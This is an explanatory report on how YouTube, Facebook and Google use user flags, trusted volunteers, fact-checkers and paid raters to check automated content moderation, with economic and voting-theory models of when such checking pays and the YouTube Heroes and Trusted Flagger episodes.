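# Crowdsourced supervision of platform algorithms: what YouTube, Facebook and Google learned from human review of automated moderation

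## How people outside a company come to check its algorithms

Crowdsourced supervision is the practice of having people outside a company check the decisions of its algorithms and report or correct errors. Software at YouTube, Facebook and Google determines what the public sees by removing posts and videos, limiting their audience or ordering them in search results. It handles more content than any staff could review by hand. YouTube reports that people upload more than 500 hours of video to the site every minute, and the company removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*. Automated moderation is the part of this software that detects content likely to break a platform's rules and removes it, limits it or sends it to a human reviewer.

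Platforms have long had report buttons, but controversies in 2016 and 2017 over false news, extremist videos and offensive search results pushed all three companies to expand outside checks on their algorithms. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (*Algorithmic content moderation*, 2020) date a substantial rise in public attention to content moderation from the 2016 US election. By the end of 2017, the companies had between them recruited volunteers, signed up professional fact-checkers and added feedback links to search results.

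### One video's path through the software

When someone tries to publish footage of a street battle on YouTube, software first computes a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint of the file, and compares it with the hashes of material that reviewers have already found to break the rules. An ordinary cryptographic hash would be of little use, as Gorwa and colleagues explain, because changing the colour of a single pixel produces an entirely different string. Platforms therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which record features that a person would notice, such as the shapes in an image or the sound frequencies over time, so that a cropped or watermarked copy still has a hash similar to the original's. If the footage matches, YouTube removes it without human review. Matching takes little computation, but it only detects copies of material that someone has already identified.

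New footage has no earlier copy to match, so the platform needs a classifier, a program that estimates how likely an item is to break the rules. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. *How enforcement technology works*, published by Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes one system that makes this prediction and a separate one that deletes the item, demotes it or sends it to a review team.

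People choose the thresholds that determine what happens to content at a given score. In *Internet Content Moderation 101* (2017), Hunter Walk drew on his time leading product at YouTube to describe three zones: green for content that may stay, yellow for doubtful content and red for content that should go. Management sets the thresholds between them, which is why Walk calls this a policy question that engineers then write into code. In a hypothetical example, a platform might leave up anything that scores below 0.6, remove anything above 0.95 and queue the rest for human review. Lowering the upper threshold to 0.9 would immediately remove more bad videos, but also more innocent ones. Raising the lower threshold would shorten the queue but leave more bad videos up. Walk adds that a platform's announcement of 10,000 extra reviewers may mean that more content will enter the queue, or only that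 the same queue will move faster.

If the video of the street battle scores 0.8, a trained reviewer watches it and can remove it, restrict it to adults or leave it up. YouTube makes an exception for material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. YouTube says that reviewers check most of its automated detections, and that the software acts alone only when its confidence is high. If the reviewer removes the video, the uploader gets an email with the reason and a link to appeal. Uploaders get a warning for a first violation and strikes for later ones, and YouTube ends the channel after three strikes within 90 days.

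If the video had scored 0.3, it would have gone up without human review, and further review would have depended on viewers. Any logged-in user can flag a video, that is, report that it breaks the rules, by picking a reason from a list. YouTube's reviewers then judge the video against all the rules, whatever reason the viewer picked, and a flag alone doesn't remove it. On Facebook, by contrast, Meta lets its software settle some user reports without a person. Someone whose content a platform removed can appeal by asking for a second look. At YouTube, a human reviewer decides the appeal, and that decision is final.

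The reviewers' decisions also become training data for the classifier, so they affect how it scores later uploads.

### Two errors, and who can see them

The software can leave up content that breaks the rules (a missed violation, or false negative) or take down content that follows them (a wrongful removal, or false positive). Both errors happen with similar footage. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, users tried to upload versions of the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times within 24 hours. As Gorwa and colleagues recount, the software blocked about 1.2 million of them at upload, so some 300,000 got through. Systems built to catch terrorist material also removed thousands of YouTube videos that activists had posted to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war. Search engines mostly rank pages instead of removing them,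 but they make milder versions of both errors when they place a misleading page near the top or a sound one far down.

Anyone who comes across a violation that the algorithm missed can flag it, because the video is still public. After a wrongful removal, usually only the uploader knows that the video existed and is gone, so platforms learn of these errors through appeals rather than flags.

Nearly all the complaints YouTube receives in the European Union come from people whose content it has acted against. EU law also lets users complain when a platform declines to act on something they reported. In the first half of 2025, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube received 483,750 complaints about action it had taken and 5,782 about action it had not. This is poor evidence that wrongful removals are the more common error,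 because uploaders have more reason to complain. An uploader may have lost income or an audience, while someone who complains about inaction must first have flagged the item and then cared enough to pursue it. Many of the complaints also had nothing to do with removal, since most of the decisions that YouTube reversed were limits on advertising revenue.

Users who have a reason to complain are not always right. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users across all the platforms the law covers have appealed 165 million decisions through the companies' own channels, and the companies reversed 30% of them. Northeastern University's teaching primer *Content Moderation Techniques* points out that people report content only after they have seen the harm, that users disagree about what is unacceptable, and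 that groups can file reports in bad faith to silence someone they dislike. It recommends treating user reports as a warning system and following them with a more robust review.

Some moderation errors go unreported. A video that breaks the rules may circulate only among people who enjoy it, and an uploader may not bother to appeal a wrongful removal. To count these errors, a company has to draw a random sample. YouTube estimates how many violations it misses by sampling views and having reviewers judge the videos. Google reported that 0.14–0.15% of all views in the second quarter of 2025 went to content that broke YouTube's rules, excluding spam. This measure cannot detect wrongful removals, because a video that the software blocked before anyone watched it has no views to sample. Google Maps samples everything that users contribute, and human evaluators there agreed with 88% of the automated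 decisions, ranging from 72% in Maltese to 94% in Greek and Norwegian. That figure covers both missed violations and wrongful removals but does not separate them. Outsiders cannot draw such a sample themselves, because only the company holds the items it took down.

### Who the outside checkers are

The people who do this work differ in whether the company pays them, how it picks them and what their answers can bring about.

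| Checker | Pay | Selection | What an answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flagger | None | Any logged-in user | Prompts the company to look at the item |
| Trusted Flagger (YouTube; now Priority Flagger) | None | Organisations, and formerly individuals, whose flags were usually right | Moves the item up the queue |
| Quality rater (Google Search) | Paid | Outside workers who score results against written guidelines | Helps Google measure its search results |
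| Community reviewer (Facebook) | Paid, part-time | Laypeople | Gives fact-checkers research on posts that software marked as possibly false |
| Third-party fact-checker | Paid under contract | Professional organisations | Leads the platform to label a false item and show it to fewer people |
| Community Notes contributor | None | Users who sign up | Puts a short correction under a post if raters who usually disagree find it helpful |

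Fact-checkers and note writers are the only outsiders who change what the public sees without the company's own reviewers also ruling on the item. YouTube gave flags from members of its Trusted Flagger programme the same human review as any other flags, though sometimes sooner. The programme once admitted individuals with a good record, but is now open to non-governmental organisations and government agencies.

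The European Union uses the term "trusted flaggers" differently, for bodies that national regulators appoint to report illegal content. These bodies sent only 22 of the 741,820 legal notices that YouTube received in the first half of 2025.

Fact-checkers have more power over each post but review far fewer posts. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) reports that more than 60 organisations worked for Facebook, but most assigned only a handful of reporters to the job, and there were far more doubtful posts than they could check. Meta ended the arrangement in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes.

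Contracted moderators are part of the system that flaggers and appellants check, not outside checkers themselves, though many have never been on a platform's payroll. They apply the company's rules on its behalf, and their verdict is the company's decision. In 2020 about 15,000 people reviewed content for Facebook and Instagram, and outside vendors employed the overwhelming majority of them. YouTube had more than 8,600 full-time equivalents working on moderation in mid-2025, including vendors' staff. Moderators also make many mistakes. Barrett quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceding in 2018 that they got more than one case in ten wrong.

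At Meta, software is now taking over much of this layer too. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on vendors as more advanced AI took on repetitive reviews, and that people would keep the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account. Large language models had already replaced roughly half of the company's human review requests, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. The models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, and in Meta's tests they make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. But employees interviewed by the Guardian say that the systems take down posts they should leave alone, particularly in languages other than English, and that users have a harder time getting mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content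 Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts can be true, since average performance may improve while the systems do badly in some languages. But with fewer moderators checking the classifier's decisions, more of the wrongful removals will come to light only if the uploader appeals.

### Reporting, deciding and training

People use "moderating" loosely for three different jobs that users do on a platform. Users can report an item, for example by flagging a video, which brings it to the company's attention but leaves the decision to someone else. They can decide what happens to the item themselves. They can also make judgments that train or test the software, and these may have no effect on the item.

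One video can pass through all three. A viewer reports it, a moderator decides, and the moderator's verdict becomes a training example. The viewer's opinion may also have some influence, since flags weighed heavily in the score that sent content to review in the systems Walk described. But the moderator supplies the label that YouTube's software learns from.

Companies seldom let outsiders decide. European law has tried to make them by certifying independent bodies to which users can take a dispute after the platform has turned them down. The verdicts do not bind the platform, so in practice an appeal to these bodies is another way of filing a report. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. YouTube lost all 12 disputes that they decided on their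 merits in the same months, and Google implemented none of the verdicts. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported that one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, could rule on only 29 of 343 eligible disputes because, it complained, YouTube had sent it no content to examine.

Outsiders do far more of the training and testing. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw built Perspective, a tool that scores comments for toxicity, and trained its first model on Wikipedia discussions that workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower had labelled for personal attacks. The workers removed no comments, but their labels affected how Perspective scored comments on other sites. Similarly, Google uses scores from thousands of search raters to judge whether its results as a whole are good enough, but the raters have no say over where a particular page ranks.

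A mistaken flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time if a reviewer checks it, while a mistaken decision takes down somebody's video. A single bad training label may do no harm among millions, but if the labellers share a misunderstanding, the software will repeat the error on every similar item.

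## The economics of checking: when outside reviewers are worth having

A company pays for every check of its software's decisions but gains only from the checks that find a mistake. Juan Mateos-Garcia, then head of innovation mapping at the UK foundation Nesta, built a small economic model of this trade-off in Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017). Facebook had just announced that it would hire 3,000 more content reviewers. Mateos-Garcia proposed crowdsourced supervision as a way to check many decisions at low cost, and gave YouTube, Facebook and Google as examples.

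### When a check pays for itself

The model starts with a video company whose software matches advertisements to videos. Let a be the algorithm's accuracy (the probability that a decision is correct), r the reward from a correct decision and p the penalty for a wrong one. A decision is then worth, on average,

E = ar − (1 − a)p

An automated decision has a positive expected value when the odds that it is correct, a/(1 − a), are greater than the ratio of the penalty for an error to the reward for a correct decision, p/r. A poor film recommendation does almost no harm, so a weak algorithm is good enough. If the penalty is 20 times the reward, the algorithm has to be right more than 95.2% of the time.

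Now let people check a share k of the decisions, at a total cost per decision of c, and correct every error they meet. Some decisions are right from the start and earn r. A fraction (1 − a)k are wrong but caught, and these also earn r. The remaining (1 − a)(1 − k) are wrong and stay wrong, at a penalty of p each. The value of a decision becomes

E = ar + (1 − a)kr − (1 − a)(1 − k)p − c

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (1 − a)k(r + p) − c, so checking pays when (1 − a)k(r + p) exceeds c. The sum r + p appears because a corrected error both avoids the penalty and earns the reward. (The post's fourth equation has k where the last penalty term needs 1 − k; its fifth and sixth equations use the correct form.)

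Checking is therefore most worthwhile when the algorithm is inaccurate, the stakes are high and checkers are cheap. Users are cheap for the company, since they watch the videos anyway and charge nothing for a report. But reporting still burdens them. The Robohub post quotes the scholar Sarah T. Roberts, who says that by the time Facebook stops a violent video, many people have seen and flagged it, giving their own labour and exposing themselves to something horrendous.

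Mateos-Garcia expected supervision to take up most of the wage bill as a company automates more decisions. An engineer's improvement to the algorithm applies to millions of decisions at once, while a supervisor has to check them one at a time. If the company keeps k constant, ten times as many decisions require ten times as many checks. He also expected accuracy to fall with scale, because the software meets stranger cases and people have more reason to game a popular system. With n decisions, the value of one more is

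kr + (a + n·da/dn)(1 − k)(r + p) − (1 − k)p

where da/dn is the change in accuracy that an extra decision brings. (The post prints r for the first term, which should be kr.) If da/dn is negative, each new decision makes all the others slightly less reliable, and growth stops paying once the value of another decision falls to its labour cost. The formal version, Mateos-Garcia (2017), in *To Err is Algorithm*, likewise gives falling accuracy, gaming and the rising cost of supervision as limits on automation.

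The decline in accuracy is a guess, which he calls his prior, and machine learning can also improve with experience. A company also doesn't have to keep coverage constant. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023, according to Meta figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is four million posts a month per reviewer, so staff alone could check only a tiny share. Meta has since handed part of the reviewing to language models, so more checks no longer have to mean more wages.

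### Checkers who make mistakes

The model assumes that human checkers never err. Mateos-Garcia calls this a very strong assumption and suggests treating biased checkers as less productive ones. But lower productivity only accounts for the errors checkers miss, and checkers who make mistakes also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a checker is right with probability q, whatever the algorithm decided, and makes the final decision. Checking a random decision then gains (1 − a)q(r + p) from correcting errors and loses a(1 − q)(r + p) from overturning correct decisions. The difference is (q − a)(r + p), so even before wages, the checker has to be more accurate than the algorithm. For example, a checker who is right 90% of the time will make a 95% accurate system worse by checking random decisions.

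Flags can change this result because they direct checkers to items the algorithm handled badly. In an example with figures invented for this report, software makes a million decisions with 95% accuracy. The company earns $0.10 from each correct decision and loses $2.00 on each error. For simplicity, all 50,000 errors are missed violations, which users can see and flag. Without checking, the company earns $95,000 from correct decisions and loses $100,000 on errors.

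A staff check costs $0.20. When staff check items at random, one check in 20 finds an error worth $2.10, so the average check gains $0.105, less than it costs. Users flag 100,000 items, of which 30% are real errors. If staff review them all and make no mistakes, the company spends $20,000 and gains $63,000. Staff find 30,000 errors, three-fifths of the total, by checking a tenth of the decisions. A random sample of the same size would have found 5,000. Staff who are right only 90% of the time would still be worth paying. The algorithm was right on 70% of the flagged items, so their review gains (0.9 − 0.7) × $2.10, or $0.42 per flag, more than the $0.20 cost.

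If staff never err, review pays as long as more than about 9.5% of flags are correct ($0.20 divided by $2.10). The company could also save the $0.20 by removing everything users flag. If wrongly removing an item costs as much as wrongly leaving one up, each correct flag would then gain $2.10 and each wrong one would lose $2.10, so more than half of flags would have to be correct for this to pay.

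| Flag accuracy | Value per flag with staff review | Value per flag without review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.01 | −$1.68 |
| 30% | $0.43 | −$0.84 |
| 50% | $0.85 | $0.00 |
| 90% | $1.69 | $1.68 |
| 100% | $1.90 | $2.10 |

At 90% accuracy the two policies are worth almost the same, and above about 90.5% review costs more than the mistakes it prevents. YouTube has reported accuracy near 30% for ordinary flaggers and 90% for Trusted Flaggers, so these cases are realistic. The thresholds depend on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a wrongful removal cost three times as much as a missed violation, flags would have to be right more than 75% of the time to justify acting on them without review.

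The company also counts only the costs it bears. If $0.50 of the $2.00 penalty fell on the company and the public bore the rest, reviewing a flag with 30% accuracy would cost the company $0.20 and gain it $0.18, so it would do better to ignore the flags. Mateos-Garcia made a similar point about hoaxes, whose cost to society never appears in a platform's accounts. How a platform earns its money matters too. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) finds, in a theoretical model, that a platform funded by subscriptions gains from more accurate moderation technology, while one funded by advertising does not necessarily gain.

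This arithmetic leaves out another benefit of random samples, which is that the company can use them to count errors and notice when the algorithm's accuracy suddenly drops. Mateos-Garcia gives this as one reason to keep some human supervision even where each error costs little. In the example, reviewing a random sample of 10,000 decisions would have a net cost of only $950 after subtracting the savings from corrected errors.

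A fixed price of $0.20 also leaves out delay. A harmful post gathers views while it waits for a reviewer, and every flag lengthens the wait for other posts. In Lykouris and Weng's model of the review queue, the software recognises only a post's type, while a human reviewer sees how harmful the particular post is. They object that fixed thresholds like those Walk described can pass over types that look safe on average but vary widely, even though these need review more than a borderline type whose posts are all alike. Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review only if the expected loss from trusting the software outweighs the delay to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations it did substantially better than rules that left out congestion, though they too assume that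 reviewers are always right.

### How much a flag tells the company

*Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) models users who make mistakes when flagging news stories. A user who sees a story may not assess it. A user who does assess it has one probability of flagging a false story and another of leaving a true one alone. These probabilities can describe users who flag almost everything, users who believe almost everything and spammers who are always wrong. Each day the platform can send a few stories to an expert, who in the model is never wrong, and it blocks those the expert finds false.

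The platform doesn't know at first which users to trust, so an algorithm called Detective uses the expert's verdicts to update its estimate of each user's accuracy. It balances the expert's time between stopping stories that are probably false and would otherwise spread widely, and checking stories that will reveal more about the users who flagged them. After experiments on a public Facebook dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues concluded that a platform has to learn its users' accuracy to make good use of their flags.

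Even a careful user's flags can be mostly wrong, because violations are rare. Suppose that 1% of stories are false, and that a user flags 80% of the false stories she reads and 10% of the true ones. Out of 10,000 stories, she will flag 80 false ones and 990 true ones, so only 7.5% of her flags will be correct, which is below the break-even point in the example above. But if two such users independently read and flag the same story, the chance that it is false rises to 39%, and with three it reaches 84%.

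### Why more judges help, and when they don't

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic result on combining judgments in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, states it for a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and that probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

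Eleven independent judges who are each right 65% of the time produce a correct majority about 85% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them err on the same item, which is uncommon when their errors are independent. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 37% of the time, and adding more judges makes the result worse. Researchers have tested in experiments whether lay reviewers are right more than half the time.

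The assumption that reviewers judge independently is harder to defend than the assumption that they are competent. Viewers of a video see the same misleading caption, lack the same context and often share political sympathies. In the extreme case, all eleven judges rely on one cue that is right 65% of the time, so they always agree and their majority is no more accurate than a single judge.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, model jurors who see the same body of evidence, which may be misleading, and who may each misread it. Adding jurors corrects for the misreadings but not for misleading evidence, so the accuracy of even a very large jury can at best approach the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

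To apply their formula to the eleven judges, suppose that the evidence points to the truth in 75% of videos and that each judge reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single judge is still right 65% of the time, but the majority is now right only 74% of the time instead of 85%, and adding judges could never raise that above 75%. When the evidence is misleading, judges reach the right answer only by misreading it, which a single judge does one time in five and a majority of eleven does about one time in a hundred.

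Judges can also copy each other. In one extension that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise decides alone. The majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right, but only if that probability stays below 1 − 1/(2q), where q is the accuracy of one voter. For voters who are right 65% of the time, the limit is 23%. Above it, the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. A popular account that tells its followers to report a video could easily have that much influence, and the company would receive thousands of flags that reflect one person's opinion.

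A platform that knows how accurate its users are can do better than count their votes equally. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the best voting rule gives more weight to more competent voters and negative weight to those who are usually wrong. Under this rule, even a spammer who is consistently wrong provides useful information, as long as he doesn't notice and change how he votes.

### One reviewer after another

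When staff review a flag, the second judge sees the item only because the first objected to it. The work of the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz on arrangements of this kind was the main inspiration for Mateos-Garcia's model. Their 1985 paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compares two ways for two fallible people to choose projects: a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if both approve it, and a polyarchy, in which either can approve it alone.

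Each person approves a good project with probability g and a bad one with probability b. A hierarchy accepts g² of the good projects and b² of the bad ones, while a polyarchy accepts g(2 − g) and b(2 − b). The hierarchy therefore rejects more good projects and the polyarchy accepts more bad ones, even though their members are equally able.

On a platform, the "project" can be the removal of a video. Suppose each judge supports 80% of justified removals and 20% of unjustified ones. If both have to agree, the platform removes 64% of the videos that break the rules and 4% of those that don't. If either can remove a video alone, the figures are 96% and 36%. A company has chosen the hierarchy if it acts on flags only after staff confirm them. It misses more violations but wrongly removes fewer videos.

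The two arrangements differ only when the judges disagree, so the choice depends on the disputed videos. With the figures above, the judges split on 32% of videos, whether or not the videos break the rules. If 30% of the videos under review break the rules and both errors are equally harmful, the company should require both judges to agree, because most of the disputed videos follow the rules. But if a missed violation does three times as much harm as a wrongful removal, the company should let either judge remove a video.

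Sah and Stiglitz show that a company could in principle eliminate nearly all errors by stacking enough layers of hierarchies and polyarchies, provided that its reviewers do better than chance and err independently. A second moderator who follows the same mistaken guideline as the first adds expense but little accuracy. Cost prevents companies from adding that many layers, because each one adds less accuracy than the last while expenses climb quickly. Their later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), works out how large such organisations should be when every evaluation costs money.

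If a removal can be appealed, the video stays up if either reviewer clears it. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) gives an economic reason for courts to allow appeals that also applies here. The losing party often knows whether the decision was wrong, and appeals let the court use that knowledge while reconsidering only some of its cases. Flags reduce the amount of checking needed in the same way. Both appeals and flags depend on people complaining more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

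### Why people report, and what rewards do to them

So far we have treated flag accuracy as fixed, but it depends on who chooses to report. Reporting is a public good. The reporter spends the time but has already seen the video and gains little from its removal, while everyone who would otherwise have seen it benefits. Each viewer can also hope that somebody else will report it, so theory predicts too few reports.

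It also predicts that the people who do report will be unusual. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models a meeting that anyone may attend, at some cost, and whose outcome is a compromise among those present. People attend only if their absence would move the outcome far enough from what they want. In a large population each person has little effect on the outcome, so the share who attend falls towards zero. People whose views are close to the likely compromise lose least by staying away, so those who attend hold extreme positions.

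Osborne and colleagues use the example of ancient Athens, where no more than about 6,000 of some 30,000 eligible citizens attended the assembly, and the city later began to pay them for coming. Turner and Weninger (2005), in *Meetings with Costly Participation*, tested the theory on public meetings about clam fishing off the US Atlantic coast. Firms that wanted extreme policies were much more likely to take part than firms that wanted moderate ones. The comparison with flagging is loose, because a meeting sets a policy, whereas a flag raises a question that may have a right answer. It fits best where a platform lets the number of reports influence what happens to a post.

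Paying users can increase the supply of reports, but rewarding volume brings in bad ones. A user who earns a point for every flag has no reason to watch the video first. Random flags in the worked example would be right 5% of the time, below the 9.5% at which review breaks even. Rewarding only the flags that staff uphold is not enough, because a blind guess takes almost no effort and is sometimes right. The company could also penalize rejected flags. If an upheld flag earns ten points and a rejected flag loses one, a user gains on average only when the flag has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right, which is close to the company's own break-even point.

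Such a scheme needs a staff verdict on every flag. Rewarding users for agreeing with each other would cost less, but it gives them a reason to predict the majority view instead of reporting their own. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) model a reviewer who weighs a private belief against the expected penalty for disagreement, and prove that such penalties increase conformity and silence minority reviewers the most. They looked for this effect in Community Notes, which since September 2022 has let users write notes only if they have a record of ratings that match the final outcome. The share of raters aligned with the minority fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Elon Musk took over the platform in October 2022, so other changes may account for part of this shift. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight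 to raters whose judgments are consistent after the model adjusts for their usual leanings, even if they often disagree with the majority. On past data, this method predicted ratings better than the deployed one.

Influence over what gets removed is itself a reward, and it appeals most to people with a stake in the outcome. A business gains if its rival's video disappears, and a political group gains if its opponents fall silent, whether or not the content broke any rule. If staff reject nine out of ten false flags, only one in ten succeeds. Acting on flags without review would let them all succeed, making coordinated false reporting far more attractive. The table above shows that a company with 90% accurate flags could drop review at almost no loss if accuracy stayed the same. But if the change drew in enough false reports to reduce accuracy to 80%, the value of a flag would fall from $1.69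 to $1.26.

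## YouTube: flags, trusted volunteers and the Heroes programme

Between 2006 and 2016, more than 90 million people flagged a video on YouTube, according to the company's *Why flagging matters*, and over a third of them flagged more than one. By 2016, daily flags had grown by more than 25% in a year. Staff checked flagged videos around the clock. A group that flagged videos to silence a channel could waste reviewers' time, but a video that followed the rules came down only if a reviewer made a mistake.

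These figures show that people were willing to report, but not how useful their reports were. YouTube removed 92 million videos in 2015, but that total includes videos caught by spam-detection software as well as by user flags. YouTube named the five countries whose users flagged most accurately (Indonesia, Turkey, Germany, Ukraine and France) but didn't say how accurate they were. Nearly two-thirds of flaggers had reported only one video, so YouTube had almost no record by which to judge them. Tschiatschek and colleagues' advice to learn which users to trust works only for people who flag often.

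### Choosing flaggers by their record

In 2012, YouTube noticed that some users flagged many videos and were nearly always right, so it started the Trusted Flagger programme. The programme gave these users and a number of organisations a tool for reporting several videos at once, and staff reviewed their flags before those of other users. The Verge's *YouTube has an elite group that hunts and kills content* (2014), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that members could flag up to 20 videos at a time and that the programme had about 200 members. Fewer than ten were government agencies, and the vast majority were individuals. Membership was by invitation. Schroeder noted in *Just how trustworthy is YouTube’s ‘Trusted Flagger’ program?* that the company had said little publicly about how it recruited members, though people could nominate themselves.

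Finding good reviewers this way took little extra work, because YouTube chose them using decisions its staff had to make anyway. The method also resembles the weighted voting that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, except that Trusted Flaggers got a better place in the queue instead of extra votes.

In 2016 YouTube said that Trusted Flaggers' reports were accurate more than 90% of the time, three times the rate for the average flagger. It did not explain how it had calculated either figure. According to The Verge, the 90% included videos that staff restricted to adults as well as those they removed. YouTube uses age restrictions for videos that don't break its rules outright, so the share of flags that uncovered a real violation would have been lower.

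YouTube's staff also decided which flags counted as accurate, so if a reviewer and a flagger misread a rule in the same way, the company recorded a success. YouTube had picked these members because its staff agreed with them, so their continued agreement was unsurprising.

Accuracy also does not measure how many violations the flaggers left unreported. In Vice's *‘Are you Batman?’* (2018), one volunteer told Adrianne Jeffries that they had filed more than 43,000 reports with 98.6% accuracy. Anyone could reach that figure by reporting obvious spam and skipping every video that needed thought, and nobody outside the company can tell whether this volunteer did so.

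The figure for ordinary flaggers is even less reliable. An average over flaggers gives the same weight to someone who flags one video as to someone who flags a thousand, so it may differ from the share of flags that are correct. People sent YouTube over 30 million flags in the last quarter of 2017. Vice reports that ordinary users sent 94.9% of flags that quarter, leading to 402,335 removals, while individual Trusted Flaggers sent 4.8%, leading to 1,131,962. Ordinary users were more accurate than this suggests, because many of them flag the same video and the count leaves out age restrictions and anything the software had detected first. The gap in accuracy between the two groups still looks much wider than threefold.

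### Points for flagging

In September 2016 YouTube announced a larger volunteer programme, YouTube Heroes. Volunteers would earn points for adding captions and subtitles, answering questions in the help forums and accurately reporting videos that broke the rules. The company first admitted a select group with good records and invited others to apply.

Volunteers earned points to move up levels. Level 2 gave them access to workshops and online gatherings. At level 3, volunteers who had shown their skill could flag several videos at once and moderate posts on the programme's own community site. Huddleston (2016) reported in *YouTube Is Looking for Volunteers to Improve Its Site* that they could later get early looks at new products. Heroes could also see when YouTube removed a video they had reported. YouTube did not give all users a page showing the status of their flags until April 2018,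 when it published *More information, faster removals, more people*.

Creators reacted angrily to the plan. Within two days the promotional video had 342,033 dislikes and 5,500 likes, according to NDTV, and its comments were closed. Silicon Republic quoted Philip DeFranco, a prominent YouTuber, who compared the plan to handing out guns and badges to anyone who wanted them because nobody had built a police force. PewDiePie, another prominent YouTuber, made a satirical video that likened the plan to Nazi Germany. Some creators had already been mass-flagged by people who disliked them, and these creators expected more of it.

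Part of the anger came from a misunderstanding, as Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad And The Misunderstood Of 'YouTube Heroes'* explained. The promotional video gave the impression that volunteers would police the comments under other people's videos, but they could moderate only an obscure forum. Staff would still review every flagged video, and Trusted Flaggers had used the bulk tool for years. Captions earned points far faster than flags, so Techdirt concluded that YouTube mainly wanted translations.

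The points were a more serious problem than the bulk tool. Techdirt argued that the tool only saved time, while points gave people a new reason to look for offences. YouTube rewarded only accurate reports, and it could deduct points for abuse under the programme's rules, which a reader quoted beneath the article. But the rules set no fixed penalty for a wrong flag, so a volunteer could not tell whether guessing would earn more points than it lost. Staff review was the other safeguard, but it protects creators only if the reviewers have time to do it well.

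Ethan Klein, of the channel H3H3 Productions, objected that YouTube should pay people for this work so that they would be impartial and competent. A fixed wage would remove the incentive to file as many flags as possible, but a fee per flag would create the same incentive as points.

After the backlash, YouTube split Heroes in two. The Trusted Flagger programme continued for people whose flags were highly accurate, while YouTube Contributors took on captions, subtitles and forum answers. YouTube still encouraged Contributors to report violations. It now lists their work as forum answers and instructional videos, and does not mention flags or captions. The concern about points was never tested publicly.

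### Reports that nobody answered

Advertisers caused YouTube's next crisis. In March 2017 the British government suspended its advertising on the site after public-sector advertisements appeared beside videos with homophobic and antisemitic messages. Marks & Spencer and HSBC also withdrew, and Google apologised, according to Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017). Ingram's *Google Scrambles After British Government, Media Outlets Pull Ads* (2017) reported that the Guardian and the BBC had also pulled their advertisements. In terms of Mateos-Garcia's model, the penalty for a missed violation had risen sharply, because a harm that had mostly fallen on the public now cost the company revenue.

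Google responded with more software and more outside experts. In June Google's *Four steps we’re taking today to fight terrorism online* promised to add 50 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to the 63 organisations already in the Trusted Flagger programme, and to support them with grants. Google reasoned that software could find suspicious videos but would have difficulty judging context, since footage of an attack that the BBC broadcasts as news may be propaganda when someone else uploads it. The Counter Extremism Project's *Google's Blog Raises Serious Questions* asked how the company vetted its flaggers and how often its detection technology was wrong.

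By the autumn, 35 of the NGOs had joined, according to YouTube's *An update on our commitment to fight violent extremist content online* (2017). Of the videos YouTube had removed for violent extremism in the previous month, 83% were taken down before a person flagged them.

In August, the BBC article *YouTube child protection mechanism 'failing'* (Wendling, 2017) reported that one Trusted Flagger had sent YouTube more than 9,000 reports about suspected child predators in December 2016 and that, by his account, the company had processed none of them. YouTube took three months on average to review his reports. A small group of Trusted Flaggers also tested the public reporting form. Over 60 days they reported 526 accounts, mostly for comments on videos made by children and young teenagers. They received 15 responses, seven of which led to action.

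A missing response doesn't prove that nobody read the report, and the claim about the 9,000 comes from a single anonymous volunteer. But YouTube declined an interview, and its statement to the BBC gave no figures. The volunteer said that when staff eventually reached his reports, they generally applied the rules correctly and closed the accounts. If he was right, the flags were good and the reviewers competent, but YouTube employed too few reviewers to keep up. The company's 90% accuracy figure could not measure this shortfall, because it could only cover flags that someone had reviewed.

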